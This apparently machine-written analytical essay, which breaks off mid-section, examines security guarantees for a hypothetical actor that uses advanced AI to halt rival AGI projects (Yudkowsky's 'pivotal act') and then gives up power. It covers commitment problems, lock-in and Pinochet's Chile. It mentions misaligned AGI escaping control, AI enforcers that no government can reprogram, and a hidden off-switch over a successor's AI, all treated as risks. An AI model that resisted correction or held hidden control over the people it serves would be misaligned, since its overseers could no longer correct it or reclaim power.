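# Security guarantees for an actor that halts dangerous AI development and then gives up power

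## Why an actor that halted AI development might refuse to step down

Security guarantees for a stabilizing actor are promises to protect a state, coalition or company that used advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI and then gave up the power it gained. The topic comes from a small literature on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Writers in that literature fear that a badly built AGI could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. Some of them conclude that whoever first builds a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects. Nobody has done this, and it may never be possible.

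An actor that halted dangerous AI development would hold extraordinary power. If it never gave up that power, the result could be lock-in, in which the people living under one actor's rule can no longer change that rule. The hope is therefore for a handover, in which the stabilizing actor transfers its power to another authority, the successor. By then the actor will have made enemies. It may have destroyed other people's property, broken into their networks and coerced their governments, and nobody can hold it accountable while it stays in power. Stepping down ends that protection, so an actor that expects retaliation (harm from courts, seizure of its assets or force, because of what it did) has a reason to delay the handover even if it sincerely meant to leave. A promise of forgiveness alone may not persuade it. A guarantee adds a stated means of enforcement to the promise.

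### The pivotal act

The best-known name for the halt is "pivotal act", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) uses it for a single large task, done with a powerful AI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI, one whose goals would lead it to destroy the world. He argues that the chips used to train AI systems (GPUs) are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If every large developer holds back, weaker ones will still catch up eventually unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. Building only a weak, harmless system doesn't help either, because somebody else will build a strong one. So the leader has to act while few others have AGI, and the act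 has to be strong enough to prevent the rest from building it.

Yudkowsky's stock example of an act that would halt dangerous AI development is "burn all GPUs". He does not advocate it. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power the task would take, and he picked it because every real candidate he knows of is outside what people will discuss in public. He also denies that a gentler act would work, since an AI that is safe only because it is weak could not stop the next project from catching up a year later.

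According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term "pivotal act" originally covered any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but most people picked it up from context. Only a pivotal act in the narrower sense, one that stops everyone else's dangerous projects, produces a stabilizing actor.

Sceptics of the plan have asked what the team would do after destroying the GPUs, since factories can make more. To make the halt last, an actor would have to keep finding and suppressing new projects. Governments would treat it as an enemy, so it would need either to withstand their armed forces or to win them over. Defenders have answered that military strength may not be necessary, since AI-written propaganda might maintain the halt without angering governments. Even so, someone has to keep the halt in force, and a developer that does so has taken over part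 of the work of governing the world.

### Andrew Critch's objection and the shared alternative

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a plan to halt AI development by force does damage long before anyone carries it out. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) lists four forcible methods: hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data, sending out tiny robots that find and destroy AI hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to get competitors closed down by legal means, and displaying a powerful threat to bargain from. All but the media campaigns would be crimes in most countries. An organisation that plans such things must hire people who can live with a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that outsiders will stop cooperating with it, that its staff will distrust one another as the team grows, and that once it has a powerful system it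 will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut it down. Rival developers who learn of the plan will fear for their property and physical safety, and will race harder.

Critch also disputes the argument that the first developer of AGI must use it to destroy other projects' hardware. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he argues that well before the first developer could destroy the hardware, it will have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate. He wants humanity to own tools for disabling hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

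A sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), sets out his alternative. He imagines a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed this on the world, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each put a part in place, one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. The process would be slower and need far more coordination, but it would not alarm everyone at once.

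Yudkowsky replied beneath the post, asking who would control the emitters, what violence countries would face if they refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and whether the plan included killing the leaders who opposed it. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. Other defenders of the unilateral act argued that, whatever its drawbacks, one determined actor is far more likely to achieve a halt than all the major governments acting jointly. They noted that governments have not jointly banned gain-of-function research, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, although a plague is much easier to understand than a failure of AI alignment and no giant industry stands to profit from the research. One of them estimated that acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Neither side offered a calculation,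 and the estimate covers only the chance of achieving a halt rather than what follows, such as whether the actor ever gives up its power.

Critch's version has the advantage on that last matter. A shared process spreads the blame and the power, and much of what each participant did would be lawful under its own government's rules. There might be no single holder of power to persuade to leave. But if Yudkowsky is right that the emitters need a controller, the controller would have to be persuaded to give up power. Critch's argument about intentions also applies to guarantees. If governments announced in advance that they would shelter whoever halted AI by force, such plans would be easier to adopt, and rivals would have more reason to fear them.

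### Whether anyone could gain that much power

To halt AI development by force, an actor would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and to keep that position. Analysts disagree about whether AI could provide one, and the disagreement is mostly about nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, but it would still have to fear the rival's warheads. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them, perhaps because it had sensors that reveal submarines, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops whatever survives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *The three main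 doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects the advantage from AI to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is more cautious, warning that a large lead in AI could change the old assumption that nobody can disarm a nuclear power in a first strike.

Some analysts doubt that a lead in AI would let a state dominate its rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart the leader's weapons and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others argue that rivals would soon obtain any advantage through spying. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a state far ahead in AGI cannot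 fully impose its will while a rival can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that armies adapt to one another, which leaves even a perfect intelligence few easy victories.

Those who doubt that AI could let a state escape nuclear retaliation seem to have the stronger case for now, because the bar is so high. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that an aspiring hegemon must bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level, which would require several difficult technical conditions to hold. A strike that missed a few submarines could leave the expected harm too high. Still, nobody can test this, and the technology does not exist. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior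 national security figures and found none who felt confident of predicting the outcome. As an illustration, not a forecast, they suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. Ten years of work would then yield a century of progress. By the time the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines entered service, the science would have advanced more than it otherwise would have over that submarine's entire planned service life.

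The guarantee an actor needs depends on whether its advantage is complete or partial. An actor with a complete advantage would go from near-invulnerability to ordinary weakness by handing over power, and its safety would then depend entirely on the promises it received. An actor with a partial advantage, able to cripple rival AI projects but still vulnerable to missiles, would never have been safe. It would lose less by stepping down, and its enemies might attack before it did. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds.

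### Governments, coalitions and companies

If the stabilizing actor is a government, its officials could be imprisoned, but the state itself has most reason to fear attack on its territory and demands for reparations, like those the victors imposed on Germany after the First World War. Unlike Germany, the stabilizing actor would still be undefeated when it negotiated its exit, so it could refuse terms that Germany had to accept.

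A coalition of states would share these fears, and its members would also have to worry about one another. A successor might forgive one member in exchange for evidence against the rest. An election in one member state could bring in a government eager to disown the halt. Protection that satisfied the strongest member might leave a small one exposed, which could then hold up the handover if its consent was necessary.

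Unlike a state, a company has no army or territory of its own, and its buildings, bank accounts and staff are all within some state's jurisdiction. Its leaders would fear prison, and they and their shareholders would fear confiscation of their assets. The company also depends on a home government that may not have authorised what it did and may be glad to blame it.

The boundary between company and state can blur. Patell and Guest observe that companies currently seem to have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI in the United States, but that the government may buy the most strategic capabilities or draw closer to the firms that make them. Foreign governments may also assume a link that doesn't exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman play at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.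 A company that halted foreign AI projects on its own initiative could therefore provoke an attack on its home country, which would then want protection too.

### Four kinds of retaliation

After a handover, harm could reach the former stabilizing actor by four routes:

- Criminal prosecution, in which a national or international court tries individuals for acts such as hacking, sabotage or killing. The penalty is usually prison, and it falls on people rather than on the state or company they served.
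- Civil claims, in which the owners of destroyed data centres, or people whom the halt injured, sue for compensation. Demands for reparations are the equivalent between states.
- Seizure of assets, in which a government freezes accounts, nationalises data centres or takes the AI models themselves. It may do so by decree, without any court having found anyone at fault.
- Armed or cyber attack, by the successor or by some third party with a grievance.

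An actor that halted AI development needs protection against each kind of retaliation, and may stay in power if even one threat is left uncovered. Suppose that a company breaks into the data centres of rivals in two foreign countries, erases their models, and keeps them from rebuilding for five years. It then agrees to hand its systems to an international authority, and its home parliament passes a law that forbids any prosecution of its executives. Even if that law is perfectly reliable, the owners of the erased models can still sue, and a judgment for the cost of five lost years could bankrupt the company. The law also doesn't bind courts in the two foreign countries, or stop either country's intelligence services from attacking the company's servers. A military ally could promise to defend the company against attack, but the owners could still sue and the chief executive could still be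 arrested on landing at a foreign airport.

### Three promises that are easy to confuse

Discussions of the scenario tend to conflate promises that different parties make. The stabilizing actor promises to give up its power, and whether it keeps that promise becomes clear on the day of the handover. It also promises not to misuse the power in the meantime. It could break either promise while keeping the other, by governing mildly but never stepping down, or by abusing its power for years and then stepping down on schedule.

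Most existing work concerns the misuse of a dominant position. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, so that they would not start a war to prevent that advantage. They find that such a promise is hard to make believable if the adversaries are certain the advantage is coming, and easier if they are unsure whether it is possible or whether the United States would exploit it. The promise does not cover when, or whether, the dominant state will give up its position.

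The stabilizing actor must believe its successor's promise not to retaliate before it gives up the power that would let it punish a breach. For this reason, a shift in power between two parties often undoes what they agreed beforehand. The promise must also last for as long as anyone who remembers the halt might want revenge, so it has to bind governments that do not yet exist.

A successor may be willing to forgive the sabotage that stopped the other AI projects, because it believes this averted a catastrophe, but not what the actor did with its power afterwards. An actor that abused its position will therefore not feel safe enough to leave if the successor's promise of safety covers only the halt. But a promise that covers everything would let the actor abuse its position without being punished.

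## What makes a promise not to retaliate believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep, because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes or because breaking it will be impossible. A sincere promise is not necessarily credible, because a successor could mean its promise not to retaliate and still have good reason to break it ten years later. Patell and Guest note that people sometimes believe promises that meet neither condition. A stabilizing actor that made this mistake would discover it only after giving up power.

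### The commitment problem

The standard account of why such promises fail comes from research on war. War destroys lives and property, so two states could almost always do better by agreeing, without fighting, on the division that a war would probably produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two reasons why they sometimes don't. One is that states hide their strength and resolve and have reason to lie about them. The other is that a state may be unable to bind itself to a bargain that both sides prefer to war. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on the other's word. Repeated dealings build trust between merchants, but they don't help here because the victim would be dead and unable to punish the betrayal.

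The case closest to a handover is one in which power shifts between the two sides. Suppose a state expects its rival to grow much stronger. The rival would willingly promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might prevent an attack today. But once it is strong, it will be able to demand more, and the weaker state will have to give in. Both can see this in advance, so the declining state may attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that this can happen even if neither state is greedy or misinformed. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded later, because the peace it would have to accept is bad enough. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies his argument to the run-up to superintelligence, when rivals might strike before the leader finishes. In a handover, the dominant actor is the one that has to trust a promise.

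*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) turned the argument into a general condition. Two parties divide a stream of benefits, and either can use force to lock in a share, which destroys some of the stream. The party that is weak now must persuade the party that is strong now not to fight, partly by promising it future benefits. But the weak party cannot credibly promise to accept less than it will be able to take by force once it is strong. If the most it can credibly offer is worth less than what the strong party could seize today, the strong party uses force. This happens when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. If two states are patient and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are disputing, then by Powell's formula the declining state attacks when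 it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. Handing over complete dominance would cut that chance from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

The handover only partly resembles the situation that leads to preventive war. Between rival states, power shifts whether or not the declining state agrees, but a stabilizing actor loses its power only by giving it up. If it distrusts the promise, it can stay in power without attacking anyone. Because staying would harm it far less than a war would, a weak promise is even less likely to persuade it. Fearon describes a closer parallel in disputes over strategic territory, where the concession itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use the islands to press for more, and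 the Winter War followed. Finland was the weaker side and risked invasion by refusing, whereas an actor with a complete advantage would risk little by keeping its power.

Powell also reports a later result of Fearon's, that the two sides never fight if each concession shifts the odds of winning only slightly. But in that model the opponent always demands the most that the conceding side will accept, and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. An actor that gave up its power in many small steps might therefore avoid a fight and still end up with nothing to protect it.

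### A model with two decisions

A small model separates the successor's decision to retaliate from the actor's decision to step down. Let G be what the successor would gain by retaliating, for example seized assets or votes. Let m be the penalty for breaking its promise and q the chance that somebody imposes it. The successor retaliates if

G > q × m

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 20 and m is 50. The successor retaliates if q is 0.3, because the expected penalty is only 15, but refrains if q is 0.5, because the expected penalty is 25. The break-even chance is 0.4. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the break-even chance to 0.2, so a more severe penalty can make up for a less certain one, as long as the successor still thinks it might be imposed.

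For the actor, let S be the value of a safe retirement, K the value of staying in power, p the chance of retaliation and L the loss from it. The actor steps down if

S − p × L ≥ K

If S is 10, K is 4 and L is 60 (also invented numbers), the actor accepts a chance of retaliation, p, of at most (10 − 4) / 60, or 0.1. If retaliation would destroy the actor's home country rather than send a few leaders to prison, L might be 600, and p could be at most 0.01.

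An actor that knew G, q and m exactly would know whether the successor would retaliate, so p would be either 0 or 1. In practice it has to guess. Say it thinks there is a 90% chance that the successor would gain 20 from retaliating, and a 10% chance that the successor will be run by people whose life's work the halt erased, who would gain 100. A penalty of 50 imposed half the time would deter the first kind of successor but not the second. So p is 0.1, which is the most risk the actor will accept before leaving. Making the penalty certain would not lower p, because 50 is still less than 100. The chance p also has to include harm from anyone else. If there were a 5% chance that a foreign state would attack whatever the successor did, the actor could accept only about a 0.05 chance of harm from the successor.

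No guarantee can work if K is larger than S, because the actor then prefers power even to a perfectly safe retirement. But it has reason to pretend that it stays out of fear, since asking for ever stronger guarantees looks better than refusing to go. Outsiders cannot observe S or K directly, so Fearon's other cause of war, hidden information that one side has reason to misrepresent, is also an obstacle.

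Whether a government gains by staying in power also depends on whether it counts the country's income or its own party's share. Powell shows that leaders may choose a war that leaves their country worse off if fighting improves their chances of keeping office. A government deciding on a handover could reason the same way. Suppose that the governing party enjoys three quarters of the country's income while in office and one quarter in opposition. If it hands over power, the country keeps all of its income and the party has an even chance of staying in office, so the party can expect half of that income. If it refuses, the country loses a fifth of its income to sanctions and unrest, but the party's chance of staying in office is 0.9. It can then expect 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), or 0.56 of the original income, so it refuses. Both parties would gain if the opposition could commit itself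 to sharing more of the income after a handover, but it can't. A foreign promise to leave the country in peace doesn't affect this calculation.

### Which costs make a promise believable

G and m in the model resemble quantities in Patell and Guest's analysis of American promises to adversaries. Patell and Guest sort the costs that might back such a promise into four kinds, following Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The examples below apply this classification to a successor.

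| Kind of cost | When the promiser pays | What a successor might do | Result in the basic model of Patell and Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Pledge in public, so that a breach ruins its reputation | Works if the cost is at least the gain from breach |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Pay the former actor a large sum on the day of the handover | Reveals nothing about intentions |
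| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Fund a permanent office to monitor the promise | Reveals nothing about intentions |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Place assets in escrow | Works if the forfeit is at least the gain from breach |

In one game-theoretic model, a state is about to acquire a decisive strategic advantage. It is either restrained, with nothing to gain from exploiting the advantage, or aggressive, and only it knows which. It promises not to exploit the advantage and chooses how large a penalty it would face for breaking that promise. Its adversary sees this choice and decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the state gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. When the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain, even an aggressive state keeps its promise, so the adversary can safely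 choose not to attack.

The adversary still does not learn which type of state it faces. An aggressive state would copy any gesture that averted the war, because even the worst outcome after copying is better for it than being attacked. The penalty works instead by changing what an aggressive state will want to do later. Patell and Guest find an exception in which the adversary could tell the two types apart. If an aggressive state fears leaving its advantage unused even more than it fears a war, a heavy enough penalty could make it prefer an early war to giving the promise.

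Sunk and instalment costs don't change a state's later temptation to break its promise, because the state bears them whether or not it keeps its word. They could help only by revealing the state's intentions, but they don't do that either. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding a war than a restrained one does, so any cost large enough to deter the aggressive state from bearing it would also deter the restrained one. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. A penalty for breaking a promise can commit a state even when it reveals nothing about the state's intentions.

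Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected their judgement of how resolved a state was. The public reacted in the same way. These findings may not carry over to promises of mildness, because the respondents were judging willingness to fight. A resolved state is more willing than a timid one to sink costs to show its strength, so doing so is informative. With a promise of mildness, the dangerous state has more to gain by being believed. Even for threats the evidence is mixed. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) reported three experiments in which resolved players were more likely to sink costs, but the players facing them did not give way as the signallers had expected. His 2021 experiments found that all four kinds of cost could improve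 credibility when they were high, and that reducible costs could do so even when they were low. That is mild support for refundable deposits, though laboratory participants have far less at stake than a government would.

Patell and Guest's condition is the successor's decision rule with q set to 1, since in their model the penalty always follows a breach. The hypothetical successor with a gain of 20 and a penalty of 50 easily meets this condition, but it would still retaliate if only three in ten breaches were penalized, because the expected penalty would then be 15.

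Patell and Guest also describe "foreclosure guarantees", actions that remove the option of breaking the promise. A state might build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operator asks. Patell and Guest see several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Outsiders would have trouble confirming that the limits exist and that the state has no secret systems without them. An AI that does not design weapons may still do research that leads to weapons, and it may help build a next generation of AI without the limits.

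### When the strong side receives the promise

In Patell and Guest's case, the United States makes a promise to a weaker, worried adversary. At a handover, the successor makes the promise to the stabilizing actor, which is still the stronger side. In both cases, the promiser will be powerful when it is tempted to break its promise, and the other side has to decide before then whether to believe it.

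The rule that a penalty must outweigh the gain from breach therefore carries over. So does the result on sunk costs, because a vengeful successor would pay at least as much for the handover as a forgiving one. Both would gain the actor's power, and the vengeful one would also gain revenge. The payment may still help if the actor keeps it. A sum worth 6 would raise the value of retirement from 10 to 16, and the risk that the actor would accept from 0.1 to 0.2, but the actor would learn nothing from it about the successor's intentions.

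Patell and Guest's type-shift problem also carries over, in a worse form. A state's "type" is how much its decision-makers would want to exploit their position, which can change when new people take office or when power changes the people already there. In their model, the adversary tolerates a chance of such a change only up to what it would lose in a preventive war divided by what it would lose if the other side broke its promise. The actor's step-down rule has the same form, with S − K in place of the loss from war. War with a nuclear power is a terrible alternative, so the adversary will accept a good deal of risk to avoid it. The actor's alternative is staying in power, which may be quite pleasant, so it has less reason to accept risk. If the adversary would lose 30 in a war and 60 from a broken promise, it would accept a risk of 0.5, while the actor in the step-down model, with the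 same 60 to lose, accepts 0.1. A guarantee that would satisfy an adversary in their setting could therefore fall well short of what a stabilizing actor needs.

The power-shift problem is that the penalty for breaking a promise may look large when a state makes the promise but trivial once AI has made that state rich and dominant. How far this applies to a handover depends on who inherits the actor's position. A single government that inherited all of it could lose a deposit that once seemed enormous and barely notice. If several states shared it, none would be so dominant, and a penalty that the others imposed would still hurt.

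Patell and Guest's more hopeful findings do not apply to an actor that gives up power. In their setting, adversaries are easier to reassure when they doubt the other side's advantage. A stabilizing actor has no such doubts, because it already holds the power it will hand to its successor. Adversaries might also need a promise to last only until they catch up in AI, but the former actor could not count on catching up unless the terms of the handover let it rebuild.

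The reversal helps foreclosure guarantees in one respect. Foreign governments would struggle to inspect American AI systems, but a stabilizing actor would be handing over systems it had built or controlled, so it could install the limits itself. The successor would then have to trust that the actor had hidden nothing else inside. Limits on AI would also leave much of the danger in place, because a successor could still retaliate with prosecutors, police and tax inspectors, which no government can do without. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI agents that bind themselves. An unbreakable promise not to retaliate could not be corrected if it turned out to shield the wrong people.

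### A successor that changes government

One reason bargains fail, according to Powell, is that one US Congress cannot bind the next. A successor that holds elections has this problem every few years. Suppose each four-year term carries a 3% chance that a government comes to power and retaliates. The chance of retaliation is then about 9% over three terms, which an actor with a limit of 10% would accept, but about 11% over four terms and 26% over ten. To stay within the limit for forty years, the risk in each term would have to be about 1%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger to individuals, who have fewer years left to lose as time passes, but not the danger to a state or a company, which may have as much to lose in forty years as on the day of the handover.

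A later government may also have different incentives from the one that signed. Suppose the signers would gain 20 from retaliating but face a 0.5 probability of a penalty of 50, so the expected penalty of 25 deters them. Suppose then that fifteen years later a party wins an election by promising compensation to the owners of erased AI models. If it would gain 30 from retaliating, the same penalty would not deter it. Retaliating would also damage its reputation less, because it never made the promise and may have campaigned against the deal.

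Patell and Guest's remedies include appointing officials with a record of restraint and keeping up regular diplomacy, so that other states can notice when intentions change. These remedies suit cases where the other states can still respond, but a former stabilizing actor might see a hostile government coming years ahead and be unable to do anything about it. A penalty is more likely to survive a change of government if it can be carried out without the new government's cooperation, as when the assets at risk are in another country.

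### A successor that values its word

Damage to reputation is the easiest penalty to impose, because nobody has to administer it. Let R be what the successor would lose in future dealings if others saw it break its promise. It then retaliates only if G exceeds q × m + R. In the failing example, where the gain is 20 and the expected penalty is 15, an R of 5 would be enough to prevent retaliation. Suppose that after a breach the successor would lose cooperation worth 1 a year, starting next year. If it values each year at 0.9 times the year before, R is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, and it keeps its promise. If it values each year at only 0.8 times the year before, R is 4, and it retaliates. A government that may soon be out of office could easily discount the future at the second rate.

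R may not be large. As with the gunslinger, a former actor destroyed by retaliation cannot refuse to deal with the successor, so others would have to. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Voters who lost property in the halt might well reward a breach. Patell and Guest also expect a state with a decisive advantage to care less what other states think of it, though they cite a survey experiment in which the prospect of a damaged reputation made assurances more credible.

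A successor might instead want a reputation for punishing actors that halt AI by force, since sheltering one could encourage the next. Fearon observes that small states sometimes fight wars they will lose to become known as hard to subjugate. A successor could prosecute for a similar reason, accepting some loss of trust to deter imitators. If it kept its promise, its best way to avoid encouraging them would be to show that the protection was a reward for giving up power, but onlookers might still see it as a reward for the halt.

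Reputation restrains a successor most when the successor still depends on others, so it must not be too strong. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting its own new strength, because its rivals then have less reason to attack it. A successor could make its promise more believable in the same way, by accepting less power than the actor gives up. The actor could destroy the rest or divide it among other states, but if the actor keeps it for its own protection, the handover is incomplete.

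## When a guarantee is a way of keeping power

Residual power is any ability the actor keeps after the handover to constrain or coerce its successor. A retired president whose former generals still defer to him has some, and so does a company that can switch off the AI systems the new government runs on. A little residual power may be harmless. A lot of it makes the handover nominal, because the old actor decides which laws the new officials may sign. Residual power becomes lock-in if nobody can ever remove it.

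### How protection could turn into lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, defines lock-in by what an ideally informed observer could predict. Before the event, several long-run futures are still likely, and afterwards only a few are. The paper rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, that key features of civilisation have become almost impossible to change, because it depends on whose abilities count. An AI system built to dislike a certain change may be able to make it and still never do so. Ord's definition is more useful for a handover, where the issue is who can change what. But the objection still matters, because a successor could be legally free to cancel the former actor's privileges and yet be staffed by AI systems that would never carry out the order.

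They make three claims about what AGI would make feasible:

- People could preserve detailed values without losing information. Nobody can ask the writers of an old text what they would think of a new dilemma. An institution could instead store a whole artificial mind in many places, with error-correcting codes, and restart it whenever it needed a ruling.
- With enough investment, AI-run institutions could pursue such values faithfully until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop. They could reset their systems to a tested state and have copies that had not met new information check those that had.
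- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what is possible and give little indication of what anyone will do. The study is most confident about storage and defence. It is less confident about faithfulness, because nobody can yet list and rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift.

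A stabilizing actor with a complete advantage might not need other powers to agree, and it would not have to want permanent rule. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant actor could first make its arrangements last a few decades and extend them later, and that leaders who only wanted safety for the rest of their lives might have reason to set up such arrangements. Much of the work, such as building a system for vetting important AIs, would come at the beginning. Suppose twelve retired leaders want AI enforcers to protect them for forty years, and no government can reprogram those enforcers. Once the enforcers exist, keeping them for four hundred years may take little more effort.

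The same study suggests that groups with conflicting values could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise, then arm them to enforce it. That would solve the commitment problem using the same technology that makes lock-in possible. But an institution could be stable against everything except a few chosen sources of change, such as democratic votes, so a guarantee might in principle be unbreakable while leaving voters free to change everything else.

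### The argument that credibility implies retained power

A sceptic can put the difficulty as a short argument:

1. A guarantee is credible only if the successor cannot cheaply cancel it.
2. Whatever the successor cannot cheaply cancel limits the successor.
3. A limit on the successor that serves the former ruler is retained power.
4. So every credible guarantee is retained power.

If this is sound, a stabilizing actor can have a safe retirement or a real handover, but not both.

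A promise not to retaliate can be credible even if nothing penalizes breaking it, as long as the successor would gain nothing from retaliating. If the halt turned out to be popular, its leaders might need no more protection than any other retired politicians. But they would be relying on the halt staying popular with governments decades later. Writing the promise into a constitution would make it harder to cancel, but constitutions often don't last. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. If constitutions failed at a constant rate, about 18% would last forty years, and each would have a 16% chance of failing in any four-year term. A new constitution need not bring retaliation, but the hypothetical actor of the previous section could accept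 only about a 1% chance of retaliation per term. Alberts and colleagues argue that democracy survives only when it enforces itself, which roughly means that the parties have their own reasons to respect the rules. Future governments would likewise need their own reasons to respect a written guarantee.

An uncancellable promise limits the successor, but the limit may be tiny. A government that cannot prosecute twelve people can still set taxes, raise an army and rewrite almost every law. Similarly, a constitutional ban on torture protects prisoners without putting them in charge of the country.

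Residual power is an ability, so a limit that helps someone doesn't necessarily leave them with power. The prisoners benefit from the ban on torture, but they can't use it to get a tax law changed. Suppose a neighbouring state holds $10 billion of the successor's money and will confiscate it if the successor jails a former leader. If the neighbour alone judges whether that has happened, the former leaders have nothing to threaten with or trade. But the neighbour has gained some power over the successor, and if it would confiscate the money whenever the former leaders asked, they would have kept power after all.

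A guarantee can also protect named people without limiting policy. A law that shields twelve retired people from prison leaves the successor free to govern as it likes, provided they really have retired. If one of them still commands troops, the law could help that person keep power. Companies are harder to protect in this way, because their property may matter to policy. If a former stabilizing company owned most of the world's advanced data centres, a promise never to seize or restrict them could prevent the successor from regulating AI at all.

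The sceptic's argument is strongest against guarantees that rest on the actor's own threats. A leader who can cut off the electricity if anyone arrests him can also threaten to cut it off over a tax rise, and somebody would have to enforce his promise to use the threat only in self-defence. But the sceptic's conclusion is too strong. A credible guarantee does have to make a successor lose something by breaking it, but its design determines how much the successor loses and whether the former actor controls the means of enforcement.

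### Five questions to ask of any guarantee

Whether a guarantee is a means of keeping power depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What can the protection do?
2. Who triggers it?
3. Can anyone use it for anything but defence?
4. Who can revoke it?
5. When does it end?

Here they are for four simple protections that a former leader might ask for.

| Question | Pension | Bodyguard | Veto over legislation | Hidden off-switch |
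|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Pay living costs | Stop an assassin | Block any law | Disable the successor's AI systems |
| Who triggers it? | Nobody, since it pays monthly | The guards, when they see an attack | The former leader | The former leader |
| Any use but defence? | Hardly, unless it is big enough to buy elections | Hardly with ten guards, but easily with ten thousand | Yes, in bargaining over every bill | Yes, as blackmail on any subject |
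| Who can revoke it? | The successor | Whoever pays the guards | Nobody without the leader's consent | Nobody, since nobody else knows of it |
| When does it end? | At death | At death | Never, unless the law sets a date | Never, and heirs could inherit it |

The pension is harmless but protects the leader poorly, because an angry successor can stop paying it. Whether the bodyguard is a way of keeping power depends on its size, and one large enough to repel an army raises the separate problem of retained armed force. The veto plainly gives the leader a share in government, but that share would be much smaller if the veto covered only bills to repeal the leader's own protection.

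The hidden off-switch is the worst of the four. It doesn't even deter retaliation, because the successor doesn't know the switch exists. The former leader would have to reveal it when the police arrived. The successor would then know that the handover had been false from the start, and would have a strong reason to find the switch and destroy it.

The answers cannot sensibly be added up, because a power to do anything is dangerous in the former leader's hands even if it expires in ten years. A protection that a successor can revoke at will is only an assurance, while one that only the former leader can revoke is a privilege that the public cannot remove. Most workable designs will require somebody else, such as a court or a foreign state, to agree before the protection is revoked.

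### Chile after 1990

In Chile, a ruler who feared prosecution and had not been defeated by force largely wrote the terms of his own exit. General Augusto Pinochet had led the country since the coup of 1973. The news agency IPS reports that his regime murdered or forcibly disappeared some 3,000 people. In 1980, when parties were illegal and there was no register of voters, the government held a plebiscite on a new constitution and announced that 67% had approved. The constitution scheduled a second vote in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate should govern for eight more years. Pinochet stood and lost, with 55% voting no. On 11 March 1990 he handed the presidential sash to Patricio Aylwin, the candidate of the centre-left Concertación coalition.

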